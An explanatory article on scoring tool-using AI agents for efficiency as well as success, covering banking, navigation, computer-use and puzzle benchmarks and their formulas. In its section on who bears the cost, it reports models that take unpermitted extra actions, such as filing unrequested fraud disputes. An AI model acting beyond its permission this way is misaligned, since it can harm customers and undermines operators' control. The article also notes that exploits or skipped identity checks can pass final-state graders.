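# Scoring tool-using AI agents on efficiency as well as task success

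## What is solution efficiency, and why measure it?

Some AI researchers propose measuring the solution efficiency of agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by calling outside software and, in many settings, talking with a user. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) grade an agent only on whether it finished the task. A measure of solution efficiency also counts how much time, how many software calls and how many exchanges with the user the agent needed to reach the correct result, and how often it returned to matters already settled.

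Suppose a bank customer asks to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. One agent confirms the customer's identity, finds the bank's procedure in a single search, notices a $75 balance and gets permission to pay it off. It then asks why the customer wants to leave and offers to waive the fee for a year, which the customer accepts. Another agent asks for the date of birth twice, runs a dozen searches, announces that it can close the card, takes that back when it discovers the balance, and then offers the same waiver. Both agents leave the bank's records in the same state, so a benchmark that compares the final records with the correct ones gives both full marks. Averaging over more tasks will not reveal the difference.

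A tool call is one structured request from the agent to an outside program, such as a search or a database update, together with its result. A turn is one message from the agent to the user. Between turns, the agent may go through several generation rounds. A round is one pass in which the model produces output, and it may contain no tool calls, one or several. The slower agent above could therefore have run its dozen searches in twelve rounds or in one, and the customer would have seen a single turn either way. The trajectory is the full record of the messages, tool calls and results in one attempt. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. Having people play the customer thousands of times would be slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer from a script.

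### The banking tasks of τ-Knowledge

Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) argued in *τ-Knowledge* that researchers should judge agents that deal with people by solution efficiency as well as final success. They define an efficient agent as one that reaches a correct result within policy using as little time, as few tool calls and as little "conversational backtracking" as possible. Backtracking means returning to something already settled, by asking again, retracting a statement, or undoing and redoing an action. Sierra, the customer-service AI company behind the benchmark, had already raised a related idea in June 2025. Its post *τ²-bench*, about an earlier test in the same family, listed as future work a reward for finishing a task "smoothly, politely, and efficiently".

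The setting is customer support at an invented bank. The card-closing request above is one of the actual tasks, but the two agents are hypothetical. The agent can consult 698 documents on products, fees and internal procedures, which total about 195,000 tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes). It starts with 14 tools. Another 51 are mentioned only in the documents, so an agent that never finds the right page can't perform the actions that require them.

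The 97 tasks require an average of 9.52 tool calls each, ranging from 1 to 33, and information from an average of 18.6 documents. The tool-call count seems to exclude searches, because the expected sequences in the sample tasks list identity checks, tool unlocks and account changes, but no searches.

Grading compares the bank's final database with a target state. This makes success objective and lets agents take different routes, but the route doesn't affect the score. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ-bench* explains that in the original τ-bench, an agent may make any number of read-only calls and still receive full credit.

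The main metric is pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The benchmark then averages these estimates over tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, its pass^1 is 3/4, its pass^2 is 3/6, its pass^3 is 1/4 and its pass^4 is zero. The metric is much stricter than the more common pass@k, which requires only that at least one of k attempts succeed. It measures consistency, which matters for a bank, but it doesn't measure efficiency, because an agent that takes many unnecessary steps in all four attempts still has a perfect pass^4 if every attempt succeeds.

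### Equal success, unequal effort

Shi and colleagues tested six model configurations with several ways of searching the documents. The most informative comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, both set to reason at length. In the terminal condition, the agent searched the documents with shell commands such as grep, which finds text matching a pattern. In a separate condition, they gave the agent the documents it needed, so it didn't have to search.

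| | GPT-5.2, terminal | Claude 4.5 Opus, terminal | GPT-5.2, documents supplied | Claude 4.5 Opus, documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 25.52% | 24.74% | 32.73% | 39.69% |
| pass^4 | 9.28% | 9.28% | 18.56% | 26.80% |
| Shell commands per task | 49.1 | 21.1 | none | none |
| Duration per task | 1,568 s | 177 s | 1,155 s | 132 s |
| Median time per turn | 187 s | 21 s | 103 s | 16 s |
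| Cost per task | $2.15 | $4.36 | $0.24 | $1.05 |

With terminal search, the two agents scored about the same on success and had an identical pass^4. But GPT-5.2 used about 1.7 times as many tokens and 2.3 times as many shell commands as the other agent, and took about nine times as long. Success scores alone don't show these differences.

The ninefold gap in time probably comes mostly from how much each model reasons before replying and how quickly its provider serves it, rather than from searching. With the documents supplied and no searching to do, GPT-5.2 still took almost nine times as long as Claude. Shi and colleagues caution that their durations depend on the companies serving the models. There is also little sign that GPT-5.2 sent the simulated customer more messages. In the terminal condition, dividing the total duration by the median time per turn gives about 8.4 for both agents.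 This estimate is crude because it divides a mean by a median, but it suggests that both agents took a similar number of turns and that the customer waited much longer for each of GPT-5.2's.

Search counts are harder to interpret. With an ordinary search tool that returned ten documents at a time, GPT-5.2 made 18.5 searches per task on average and Claude 4.5 Opus made 8.7. If every result had been a needed document, about two searches would have been enough for the average task. Claude's searches were also better targeted: with one of the search engines, it found 57% of the needed documents in about 8 searches, while GPT-5.2 found 43% in about 18. But GPT-5.2 passed 23% to 25% of tasks and Claude passed 18% to 20%, so some of the extra searches may have helped. GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off searched least of all, at about 4 searches per task, and passed only 8% to 12%. Because an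 agent can search little and still fail, the definition ties efficiency to a correct outcome.

Efficiency depends on the search method as well as the model. Averaged over models, agents made 9.9 to 10.1 searches per task with dense retrieval, which matches documents by similarity of meaning, and 11.4 with BM25, a standard keyword method. In the terminal, they ran 28.8 shell commands per task, of which 14.5 were grep searches (the average of the paper's own table is nearer 16). Terminal search lengthened the median turn by 6.6 seconds relative to dense retrieval. Among the slowest tenth of turns, the delay was larger for some models, with terminal search taking about 10% longer than the next slowest method for Gemini 3 Pro and as much as 85% longer for Gemini 3 Flash. But terminal search also raised average success from about 17% to 19%, a statistically significant gain. Shi and colleagues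 interpret the results as agents making up for a weaker search tool by searching more often. That seems right for BM25, but the terminal is harder to call weak because it produced the best results.

To find out why attempts failed, the researchers also had language models explain each failed trajectory, then clustered the explanations. The largest of the four classes they describe, search inefficiency and unwarranted assumptions, accounted for roughly 23% of failures. In their example, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and many agents assume the customer means credit cards, although other accounts have referral programmes too. This class is awkward for an efficiency measure because it combines agents that do too much, by searching aimlessly, with agents that do too little, by guessing what the customer meant instead of adding a turn to ask.

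### Measurement and assertion

The paper gives numbers for time and tool calls, but not for backtracking, the third part of the definition. The appendix on the finer metrics covers the share of needed documents found, the share of expected actions taken and a significance test. It contains no formula for backtracking and no combined efficiency score, and the results tables do not report turns per task. It is also not always obvious what would count as backtracking. In a sample conversation from the paper, the agent freezes two debit cards, then unfreezes and cancels them because the customer only later concludes that the wallet is really gone. The agent undid its own action, but it is hard to say it did anything wrong.

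The definition of solution efficiency concerns correct outcomes, but the stated definitions of cost and duration don't exclude failed attempts. With terminal search, about three in four attempts by the best agents failed, so the averages seem to reflect effort spent mostly on failed attempts. The effort behind a correct result could be higher or lower.

Shi and colleagues also state that extra turns increase cognitive load (the mental effort a task demands of a person) and reduce trust. This is their main reason for caring about efficiency in conversations with people, but they assert it without testing it on people, since a language model played every customer. People wrote and reviewed the tasks, and two annotators checked the simulated customer's messages for errors, finding serious ones in only 4 of 194 trajectories. That is decent evidence that the simulation follows its script, but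 it doesn't show how a person feels after a third clarifying question or a three-minute wait. The claim may well be true, but supporting it requires studies of human users.

### Results since March 2026

The success scores above are already out of date. In Sierra's May 2026 follow-up, *τ-knowledge*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% on pass^1 and 20.6% on pass^4. It averaged 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2 in the same set-up. Sierra attributes the improvement to better-targeted queries. The strongest agents also searched the documents again whenever the customer brought up something new, while weaker ones searched only once, at the start.

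By December 2026, the leading models were passing about half the tasks. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a leaderboard for the same banking tasks under a later name, *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. It lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%, and charts cost, output tokens and time per task alongside the scores.

These figures are not fully comparable with those from March. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a revised version of the tasks, along with a grader that corrects errors in judging trajectories that "recover from unhappy paths". The earlier grader had misjudged some attempts that went wrong and then recovered, which are the kind that matter for studying backtracking. Scores on Sierra's own leaderboard also changed. Pinecone (2026), a database company, quoted GPT-5.5 at 46.4% in August, nine points above its May result.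 Part of the rise since March is therefore probably due to changes in the test.

Newer results do not settle how effort relates to success. A better model can need less effort. GPT-5.5, for example, searched half as much as its predecessor and succeeded more often. But a given model can often do better with more effort. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) compared two settings of one Meta model, and the setting that used more turns and 28% more reasoning scored 52%, against 47% for the other. (*Muse Spark 1.3* does not define "turns", which may mean generation rounds here.)

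### Who bears the cost

Inefficiency harms at least three parties in different ways. For the user, it takes up attention and time. The user has to answer repeated questions and follow corrections, and wait while the agent makes tool calls that are mostly invisible to them. In the terminal condition of τ-Knowledge, the median wait for a reply was 21 seconds with Claude 4.5 Opus and just over three minutes with GPT-5.2, which is a long time for someone who has lost a wallet.

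The operator, the business that runs the agent, spends money and computing. The ranking reverses on that measure, because GPT-5.2 cost half as much per task, though it kept the customer waiting nine times as long. A single efficiency score for these two agents would have to weigh the customer's time against the bank's money, and τ-Knowledge provides no way to convert one into the other. Newer models with equal scores still differ widely in cost. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, at $3.26 per task, and Claude Fable 5.1, at $7.63, both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's broader index of nine or more tests.

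Long trajectories are expensive partly because the harness commonly sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Qwen3.8 Max took 64 steps per task instead of 14 in a test of office work. Squaring that ratio gives about twenty times the input, and the reported growth was fifteenfold. Some evaluators now routinely publish resource use. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, for example, lists cost, tokens and duration per test beside accuracy.

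The third party is the system the agent acts on, which here is the bank's database and elsewhere might be a code repository or someone's calendar. Unlike a search, an unnecessary write changes that system. Sierra reports that many models carry out the expected actions correctly and then take extra actions that look helpful but that they have no permission to take, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a replacement card order. Final-state grading catches an extra action if it leaves a trace in the database, so the success score already reflects part of this harm, but it can miss a change that the agent makes and fully reverses. In a working bank, an unrequested change could also affect the customer later. Under the benchmark's policies, a pending dispute automatically blocks a credit limit increase, so a customer who never asked for the dispute could be refused an increase because of it.

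## How do benchmarks calculate efficiency from counts of turns and tool calls?

τ-Knowledge lists searches, seconds and dollars next to the success rate but doesn't combine them. Other benchmarks turn such counts into a score. Some average the raw counts, some compare them with a reference, some divide the number of successes by the effort spent, and some track how much of the task is complete after each turn. These methods can rank the same two agents differently.

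Suppose a task normally takes 8 tool calls and 5 turns, which is its reference effort. In run A, the agent reaches the correct result with 8 calls but takes 9 turns, because it asks one at a time for details it could have requested together. Its excess effort is 4 turns. In run B, the agent also reaches the correct result and takes only 5 turns, but it makes 16 calls, so its excess effort is 8 calls.

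### Raw averages

The simplest measure is the average number of steps, seconds or tokens per task. It needs no reference, but the result depends on which attempts are included. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, found that three of them took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, mostly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows. An average over all attempts therefore rises when an agent fails more often, even if its successful attempts take the same number of steps. An agent that takes 10 steps when it succeeds and 20 when it fails averages 12 steps at an 80% success rate and 18 at a 20% success rate. Leaving out the failures avoids this, but then each agent's average covers a different set of tasks.

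*Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent is only meaningfully efficient if the quality of its work remains acceptable. The survey recommends comparing success at a fixed cost, or cost at a similar level of success. The raw averages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus with terminal search were informative because the two had similar success rates, but most pairs of agents are less closely matched.

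Steps also take different amounts of time, so two attempts with similar step counts can differ widely in duration. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. On one task, setting up a user account with restricted access, Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long, because at every step it drafts several plans in parallel and a judge model picks one. Late steps could also take three times as long as early ones, because the prompt had grown.

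### Ratios to a reference path

Researchers in robot navigation faced the same problem earlier. A robot that wanders through every room before it finds the kitchen has succeeded, but not very well. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), a working group on evaluation, recommended a single main measure in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. They named it Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL:

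SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of attempts, Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A failed attempt scores 0, however short its path. The maximum in the denominator keeps any attempt from scoring above 1. The working group also required the robot to signal that it had finished, so that it couldn't get credit for passing the goal by chance without detecting it.

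SPL is hard to interpret unless the success rate is reported with it. A robot can have an SPL of 0.5 because it reaches half its goals by the best possible route, or because it reaches all of them by routes twice as long as necessary. For most purposes, the second robot is better.

Applying the formula to tool-using agents means replacing metres with tool calls or turns, and the known faults of SPL carry over. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) pointed out that short routes demand closer adherence to the shortest path than long ones do, so scores aren't comparable between datasets with different route lengths. With tool calls, one extra call lowers the score to 0.67 if the reference is 2 calls, but only to 0.95 if the reference is 20. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) added that the shortest path isn't always the fastest, and that a robot can pause or pivot on the spot without lengthening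 its path. Similarly, if an agent reasons for three minutes before each reply, the wait adds no calls or turns. Despite these criticisms, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (July 2026) still listed SPL as a key metric.

Abhyankar and colleagues used a similar ratio for computer-use agents. They recorded a human solution for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that covers programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Two graduate students took the steps from the source attached to each task, such as a forum answer, or worked them out if there was none. They checked each other's solutions, then performed them all by hand to confirm that they passed. Each task has two reference counts. The single-action count treats every click or typed entry as a step. The grouped count combines actions that a person could carry out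 from one look at the screen, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing enter. Spreadsheet tasks average 13.2 single actions and 4.5 groups.

Their Weighted Efficiency Score (WES) multiplies an SPL-like average by a penalty for long failures:

WES = [(1/n) × Σ rₜ × (human steps / agent steps)] × (1 − f/S)

The term rₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, f is the average number of steps in failed tasks, and S is the maximum number of steps the agent may take. One of the paper's cases shows the reason for the penalty. When asked to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome, GTA1 used all 100 of its allowed steps, 72 of them in loops. One loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. SPL would give this attempt zero, the same score as an attempt that gave up after three steps.

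The best of the 16 agents, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of tasks but had a WES of 15.6% on single actions and 9.6% on grouped actions. The paper concludes that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. But these multiples are the success rate divided by each score, so they include the failure penalty and aren't ratios of agent steps to human steps. If failed attempts used half the permitted steps on average, the single-action score would mean that successful attempts were about 75% as efficient as the human solution, or took roughly 1.3 times as many steps. The typical gap on successful tasks is therefore probably smaller than the paper suggests.

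The penalty also produces some rankings that few users would agree with. One version of GPT-4o, with a limit of 15 steps, completed 10.9% of tasks and had a single-action WES of 8.5%. InfantAgent, with a limit of 50 steps, completed 35.0% but had a slightly lower WES of 8.4%. And because S is each agent's own step limit, the penalty for the same number of wasted steps varies between agents. An average of 25 steps per failure halves the score of an agent with a 50-step limit but lowers the score of an agent with a 100-step limit by only a quarter.

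The agents in this comparison are also old. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a newer benchmark of computer-use speed, notes that several recent models have reported success rates above the human rate on OSWorld-Verified, so the step gap needs to be measured again with newer agents.

*An Illusion of Progress?* inverts the ratio, dividing the agent's steps by the reference steps, so lower is better. It averages the result over successful tasks only. OpenAI's Operator scored 2.6, while other agents scored about 1.0. Operator explored websites at length, for up to 44 minutes on hard tasks. The others committed to one approach and tended to get stuck at dead ends. Their lower ratio may partly reflect selection, because failed tasks are excluded and an agent that succeeds only when its first idea works will have short successes.

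Inverting the ratio also gives a single long attempt more influence on the average. Suppose an agent solves two tasks with a reference of 8 calls each, using 8 calls on one and 32 on the other. The inverted ratio averages 2.5, while SPL is 0.625, which is equivalent to using 1.6 times the reference number of calls.

### Efficiency as the headline score

Some benchmarks of 2026 make the action count part of the main result. A prominent example is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of small turn-based games played on a coloured grid. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for a completed level is

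(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needed and a is the number the agent needed. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. The Foundation, which credits SPL as its inspiration, squares the ratio because an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would otherwise still get half the credit. With squaring it gets a quarter.

A level can earn at most 115%, so that one lucky exploit doesn't dominate. This cap is applied after squaring, according to *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, although the equation in the report squares the cap too. Later levels have more weight, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes four of five levels can get at most 10/15 of the points, however efficiently it plays. The headline score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), is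 the average over all games.

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. Reasoning and internal tool calls don't count, so RHAE measures how much an agent had to try in the game, not how much computing it needed. The Foundation plots cost on a separate axis. In principle, an agent could raise its score by spending more on reasoning, but more reasoning can also reduce the total cost. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that with the standard harness, the model scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. It needed fewer actions at the higher setting, and therefore fewer calls to the model.

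When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That leaves almost no room for higher scores. *VISTA* already reports total actions too, to distinguish runs with the same RHAE.

### Successes per unit of effort

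A benchmark can also divide the number of successes by the total effort, which requires no reference count. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) report such figures for *EgoBench*, in which an agent watches a short first-person video, talks with a simulated user and calls tools. In one of the 1,590 tasks, a shopper holding two bottles of wine asks for the cheapest wine under 150 yuan from the same country as the bottle with the gold cap. An attempt is a joint success if the agent made every tool call in the annotated solution and left the database in the correct state.

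Tool precision is the share of the agent's calls that match a call in the annotated solution. Tool recall is the share of the annotated calls that the agent made, and tool F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R). The other three figures divide all joint successes by all tool calls, turns or tokens, including those in failed attempts. (A turn here is one exchange between the user and the agent.)

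| Model | Joint success | Tool precision | Tool F1 | Successes per 1,000 calls | Successes per 100 turns | Successes per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.9% | 8.40% | 14.96% | 9.95 | 7.90 | 2.69 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 22.2% | 8.92% | 15.46% | 7.89 | 4.98 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.1% | 5.47% | 9.74% | 5.50 | 3.92 | 0.60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.7% | 6.76% | 11.72% | 6.66 | 3.79 | 0.43 |
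| Qwen3.6-Plus | 16.8% | 6.17% | 10.77% | 5.72 | 3.35 | 0.52 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 13.4% | 6.61% | 11.57% | 4.16 | 2.83 | 0.33 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Omni | 7.4% | 3.47% | 6.24% | 1.90 | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.5% | 2.23% | 3.99% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 100 tool calls per joint success. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro needed about 127, although it had the highest tool precision, slightly above Gemini's. Dividing each model's success rate by its successes per call gives the approximate number of calls per attempt, which is 28 for Doubao and 35 for Gemini. Gemini made more calls per attempt but needed fewer per success because it succeeded much more often.

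All eight models made between about 28 and 39 calls per attempt, so nearly all of the 24-fold difference in their successes per call comes from their success rates. The successes-per-call column therefore adds little information about efficiency, which is a weakness of this family of measures. The token column is more useful. Gemini used about 130,000 tokens per attempt and Kimi K2.6 about 436,000. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to how the models group their calls. Gemini often sends many in one generation round, while Kimi sends only a few, so the harness has to resend the video and the conversation more often for Kimi. As a result, Kimi has more successes per call than Qwen3.5-397B but fewer per turn and per token.

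Precision is low even for the best models, with more than nine in ten calls matching nothing in the annotated solution. This can exaggerate how many calls are wasted, because the annotation lists only the key calls. An agent that looks up the same price with a different tool, or checks something twice before changing an order, loses precision whether or not the call was useful.

Liu and colleagues keep all of these figures out of the main score because they want to measure the upper limit of what agents can do. They acknowledge that an agent could pass the required-calls test while making far more calls than it needs. To limit this, they cap each attempt at a generous 200 calls (human solutions take at most 50) and check the final database, which catches unnecessary changes but not unnecessary look-ups. Leaving efficiency out seems reasonable while the best agent still fails about two tasks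 in three, since a deduction would mostly obscure what the agent can do. The case for leaving it out gets weaker as agents start to pass most tasks.

### Progress over turns

All the measures so far assess an attempt after it ends. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework called TED, which tracks progress during the attempt. Each task has subgoals, such as turning on the wifi or cancelling a particular reservation, and a language model judges which ones the agent has achieved. The progress p(t) is the share of subgoals complete after turn t.

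TED has two efficiency measures. The area under the progress curve (AUC) adds up progress, p(t), over the whole conversation, so a subgoal contributes more if the agent completes it early. Progress per turn is p(T)/T, where T is the number of turns the agent needed to reach its final level of progress. This second measure doesn't depend on the order of the subgoals or on when the agent completed the earlier ones.

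In one airline task, an agent that finished everything in its first turn scored 1.0 on both AUC and progress per turn. Another agent finished in its second turn and scored 0.982 on AUC but only 0.5 on progress per turn. The published values fit an area measured from turn 1 to the 15-turn limit and scaled to a maximum of 1. Because the limit is so high, one extra turn barely changes the AUC, but it halves the progress per turn of a very short conversation.

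Chong and colleagues recommend the AUC for tasks in which early results make the rest easier, such as a web search, where finding the right page early narrows down what remains. They recommend progress per turn for tasks such as booking a trip, where it doesn't matter whether the agent reserves the flight or the hotel first. This is sensible, but the AUC can also favor agents that act before asking for clarification, which matters for customer service. When the task was to find an upcoming reminder, GPT-5 and Mistral Nemo both had a progress per turn of 0.20. GPT-5 asked for clarification first and had an AUC of 0.61, while Mistral Nemo called tools immediately, asked afterwards, and had an AUC of 0.88. Acting first is harmless when the agent is only searching through reminders, but an agent should ask before closing a bank account, and the AUC would favor one that didn't.

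Neither measure requires the agent to complete the task. An agent that completes half the subgoals in one turn and then gives up has a progress per turn of 0.5, while an agent that completes the whole task in four turns has 0.25. Both measures also count a subgoal as complete even if the agent later undoes it, so the curve doesn't drop when earlier work is lost.

TED's main experiment varies the simulated user between an expert, who gives complete and precise answers, and a non-expert, who is prompted to be vague and always leave out key details. The table shows results on the easy airline tasks, with the expert's figure first.

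| Model | AUC, expert / non-expert | Progress per turn, expert / non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.67 / 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.37 |
| Mistral Large | 0.96 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.42 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.48 |

GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Mistral Large each completed every task at least once with both users, so their best-attempt success rates would have been the same with either user. On ToolSandbox, a second set of tasks that includes messaging and reminders, AUC dropped less for every model except GPT-5. GPT-4.1's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.92, while GPT-5's fell from 0.95 to 0.84.

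These models are well behind the current ones, and the figures average the best result in 20 attempts per task, so they describe what an agent can do at its best. The sample is also small. The pass rates on the easy airline tasks are all multiples of one fifth, which suggests that there were only five of these tasks. Still, the direction is consistent across all the models and both sets of tasks. This is expected, because an agent has to ask more questions if the user withholds information. A lower score with the non-expert user is therefore not necessarily the agent's fault, and a reference number of turns that suits one simulated user may be unfair with another.

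### The two runs under each formula

The AUC depends on when the agent completes each subgoal, so suppose the invented task has four subgoals and a limit of 15 turns. In run A, the agent completes three subgoals in its first turn and the last one in its ninth. In run B, it completes all four in its fifth turn. Both runs include all eight reference calls.

| Measure | Run A (8 calls, 9 turns) | Run B (16 calls, 5 turns) |
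|---|---|---|
| Path ratio on calls | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Path ratio on turns | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Squared ratio on calls | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Squared ratio on turns | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Tool precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Successes per call | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Successes per turn | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Progress per turn | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Area under the progress curve | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Run A scores better on every measure that counts calls, and run B scores better on every measure that counts turns except the AUC. Run A has the better AUC because its agent did most of the task immediately.

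If the two path ratios are averaged, the ranking of the runs depends on the weights. With equal weights, run A scores 0.78 and run B scores 0.75, but run A stays ahead only if calls get more than about 47% of the weight. The right weight depends on how much a customer minds an extra question and how much a tool call costs the operator, and the counts don't measure either.

### Choosing the reference effort

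The path ratios in the table also depend on where the 8 calls and 5 turns came from. In robot navigation, a program can compute the exact shortest path from a map, but a robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't have the map and has to explore. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good SPL in complex new buildings for this sort of reason, and suggested measuring people on the same routes for calibration. A conversation with a customer usually has no such map.

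A recorded solution is the obvious substitute, but it can have the same problem. The *OSWorld-Human* solutions contain the fewest steps their makers thought necessary, often taken from an answer already posted, and include no searching through menus. Comparing an agent with them measures it against someone who already knows what to do, which is a higher standard than an ordinary first-time user. The expected tool calls in τ-Knowledge would be an even stricter reference because they seem to leave out searches, so every search would count as excess effort.

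*ARC-AGI-3* instead has ten members of the public try each game for the first time. The reference for a level is the upper-median action count among those who completed it, for example the third-lowest count when four or five people finish. Because these players have to explore just as the agent does, this is the fairest reference discussed here. It is also expensive, and it doesn't represent typical players because it leaves out those who got stuck.

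Changing the human reference changes the scores even if the agents stay the same. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes a revision of ARC-AGI-3 on 14 April 2026 that replaced the second-best human with the median human as the reference, raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115% and republished fifteen games. The human action counts for those games rose by 15.8% on average. Because RHAE squares the ratio of human to agent actions, an agent that played exactly as before would score about a third higher on a level whose reference rose by that much, so scores from before and after the revision are not comparable.

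Other benchmarks use the RHAE formula with different reference values. *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games, uses the average action count from successful plays by team members who hadn't seen the rules, including their failed attempts and resets. It also reports a version based on the optimal solution. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) scored agents on AGI Maze against 70% of the maximum permitted steps, which it describes as a pragmatic threshold rather than a calibrated human baseline. A score of 100% therefore means matching a median person on one benchmark and staying under a fraction of the step limit on another.

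When a task has several valid routes, an agent may find a shorter one than the reference, which pushes the ratio above 1. WES allows this, so a shortcut on one task can make up for waste on another. SPL and RHAE cap the ratio. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level that takes a person 20 actions but that an agent finishes in 2 by using an exploit. Without the cap, the squared ratio would be 100. But a cap doesn't distinguish a clever shortcut from a skipped precaution. A bank agent that never checks the customer's identity also uses fewer calls than the reference, and it might pass a success gate based only on the final database.

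The opposite error is to penalize an agent for taking a longer route that is just as good. Tool precision is especially prone to this error because it compares the calls themselves, not just their number. An agent that solves the invented task with eight different but equally valid calls has a path ratio of 1.0 and a tool precision of zero. It also wouldn't get a joint success under EgoBench's rules, because it didn't make the required calls.

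A benchmark could reduce both errors by recording several human solutions and giving full credit to any run within their range. If successful annotators had taken between 5 and 9 turns on the invented task, run A would have no excess turns, and its score on turns would rise from 0.56 to 1.0.

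## Can a measure tell a useful tool call from a wasted one?

Suppose an agent is about to close a customer's credit card. It looks up the balance, takes a $75 payment, and looks up the balance again to confirm the payment went through. Another agent looks up the balance twice, takes the payment, and closes the card without checking. Both agents make two look-ups, so counting tool calls doesn't distinguish them. But the second agent's repeat look-up could not have revealed anything new, and it skipped the later one that could have caught a failed payment.

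Tool precision doesn't help much here, because annotated solutions tend to leave out checks. Telling the two look-ups apart requires judging what each call contributed. In 2026, researchers tried comparing each call's result with a list of facts that matter to the task, estimating whether the call raised the chance of success, and asking a language model whether the call was justified.

### Matching calls to evidence

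*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) introduces TAE-Bench, a set of 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In the 148 routine tasks, the agent applies known rules, for example by checking expense claims against a reimbursement policy. In the 43 strategy tasks, it has to work out something the materials don't state, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours recorded in a spreadsheet. The researchers ran 27 models on every task in one harness with the same 27 tools, so differences between runs should come mostly from the models.

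Each task has an evidence graph. To build it, the team had three people solve the task independently, then pooled the facts they had used, traced each one to its source, and worked backward from the required result to fill gaps. Each node is a claim that an agent may need to establish, paired with a program that checks whether a call has established it. The links record which claims support which others. In one expenses task, the contents of a receipt and the policy's rule on alcohol support classifying an expense as alcohol. An agent can satisfy the receipt node by running text recognition or by looking at the image. The graphs average 62 nodes, and a correct run doesn't have to cover them all.

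The scoring program then gives every call, apart from the final submission, one of four labels:

- Error: the call failed.
- Repeat: an earlier successful call used the same tool with the same arguments.
- Effective: the call earned direct or preparatory credit.
- Redundant: the call succeeded and was new, but earned no credit.

A call earns direct credit if it is the first to satisfy some node. It earns preparatory credit if it produced something that a credited call used. When an agent writes a script, runs it and reads the output, all three calls are Effective if the output satisfies a new node. A call that writes a script the agent never uses earns no credit. A call that satisfies ten nodes still counts as one Effective call.

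The effective interaction rate (EIR) is the share of Effective calls in a run, averaged over the runs that succeeded:

EIR = (1/N) × Σ Uᵢ / Tᵢ

Here N is the number of successful runs, Uᵢ is the number of Effective calls in run i, and Tᵢ is the total number of calls in that run. On one task that both models solved, GPT-6.1 Sol made three calls, and two of them returned new evidence, a rate of 67%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also had two such calls, but it made 15 in total, a rate of 13%.

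The table shows selected results on the strategy tasks. Calls and tokens are averages over all runs, but the EIR covers only successful ones.

| Model | Solved, of 43 | EIR | Calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 52.4% | 26.2 | 0.93 million |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 28 | 33.9% | 62.4 | 4.85 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 | 50.2% | 24.8 | 0.79 million |
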